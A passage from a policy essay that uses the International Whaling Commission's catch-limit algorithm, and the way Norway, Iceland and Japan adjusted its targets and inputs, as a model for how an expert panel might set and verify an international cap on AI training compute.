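Opponents of whaling also influenced what the scientists studied. *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017) describes how anti-whaling countries recruited new members from the late 1970s to win the vote on the moratorium, then used simple majorities to steer the committee towards subjects such as whale-watching and ship strikes. In 1997, the Commission told the committee not to consider applying the procedure to minke whales in the southern hemisphere. Goodman has belonged to Japan's delegation since 1998 and is hardly neutral, but the 1997 instruction is on record.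 It shows how a majority can control where an algorithm is used without changing it.

Whaling countries have used the algorithm outside the IWC's control. Norway was not bound by the moratorium because it had objected to it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Biuw and Øien report that Norway first used targets close to the IWC's 72 per cent but later moved to 60, which allows larger catches. Norway also lets whalers carry unused quotas forward, which for 2026 added 724 whales to a basic quota of 664 in the main hunting area. The IWC's scientists had tested this only within small areas, but Norway pools several of them, and Biuw and Øien are unsure whether this is sustainable. Carrying quotas forward has probably done little harm so far, since Norwegian whalers caught 429 whales in 2025 against a total quota of 1,406.

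The *Minke whale* advice from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute also uses the algorithm, with a target of 60 per cent. Japan also used it when it left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, explains that in some cases the team used only the IWC committee scenarios that it thought data reasonably supported, and describes some of the others as "closer to speculation". That may be good science, but a country would also shade a fixed formula this way, by arguing about its inputs. The team's 2019 figures were 174 sei and 187 Bryde's whales, while a later outside review, the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review Research and Recommendations* (2024), found limits of 56 and 154 consistent with the procedure.

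### What the whaling rule suggests for a compute cap

Scientists from whaling and anti-whaling countries managed to agree on a formula for setting catch quotas before anyone knew what quota it would produce for each stock, and they could test it on simulated whale populations. An AI panel could likewise test candidate rules on simulated futures in which methods improve threefold or sixfold a year, a company hides a result, and a fifth of the members shade their answers.

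Whale managers, like tuna managers, can correct a quota that was too high, because a later survey should find fewer whales and the algorithm will then lower the quota. AI regulators may have no chance to correct a cap that was too high, which is a reason to use a lower percentile than the 41st and to limit how fast the cap can rise.

The whaling talks failed partly because the commercial catch limit stayed at zero without an agreed scheme, so opponents of whaling lost nothing by delay. For AI the default is no cap, so delay would suit the states with the largest training runs. A treaty could change this by imposing a provisional cap low enough that those states would want the panel's estimate to replace it. Cautious states might then stall to keep it, which is a reason to give the provisional cap an expiry date.

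A fixed rule also makes shading more valuable, because politicians setting a cap themselves can discount an estimate that looks slanted, while under a formula every tenth of an order of magnitude in the lower tail changes how much compute companies may use. Many experts are wary of such rules. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey were neutral on average (0.00) about strict rules that would bar a system for exceeding a risk threshold, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable. A compromise would let a large majority of the parties override the formula, provided they published their reasons and the risk they were accepting.

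### Independence and ownership

Governments find it easier to disown a report they had no part in, which is a drawback of using an independent panel. The IPCC has government delegates approve text line by line partly to prevent this, since a minister can't easily reject a sentence that the ministry's own delegate accepted.

The history of whaling suggests that helping to create a procedure commits governments to it less than one might hope. Member governments of the International Whaling Commission nominated many of the scientists on its committee, asked for the procedure, chose its target and formally accepted it, but never put it into effect. Norway, Iceland and Japan kept using the algorithm despite decades of quarrels with the commission, presumably because it made their quotas more respectable. They changed the target and some of the inputs but not the algorithm itself.

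It seems best, then, for governments to make the choices that belong to them before the panel begins: the dangerous capability, the acceptable risk, the way of combining members' probabilities, the minimum width and the provisional cap. The panel would then produce the numbers and the text without needing governments' approval. Any government could publish an objection, and the panel would have to answer it.

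Governments could also check the arithmetic. Japan's team calculated its quotas with a Norwegian computer program, and a compute treaty could similarly require the panel to release its program and inputs, so that a government that doubted the estimate could rerun it with different assumptions. The obstacle would be developers' test results, which they will want to keep confidential and which could change the cap more than any other input. Inspectors from several rival states could examine those results in a secure room and certify that the panel had used them correctly.
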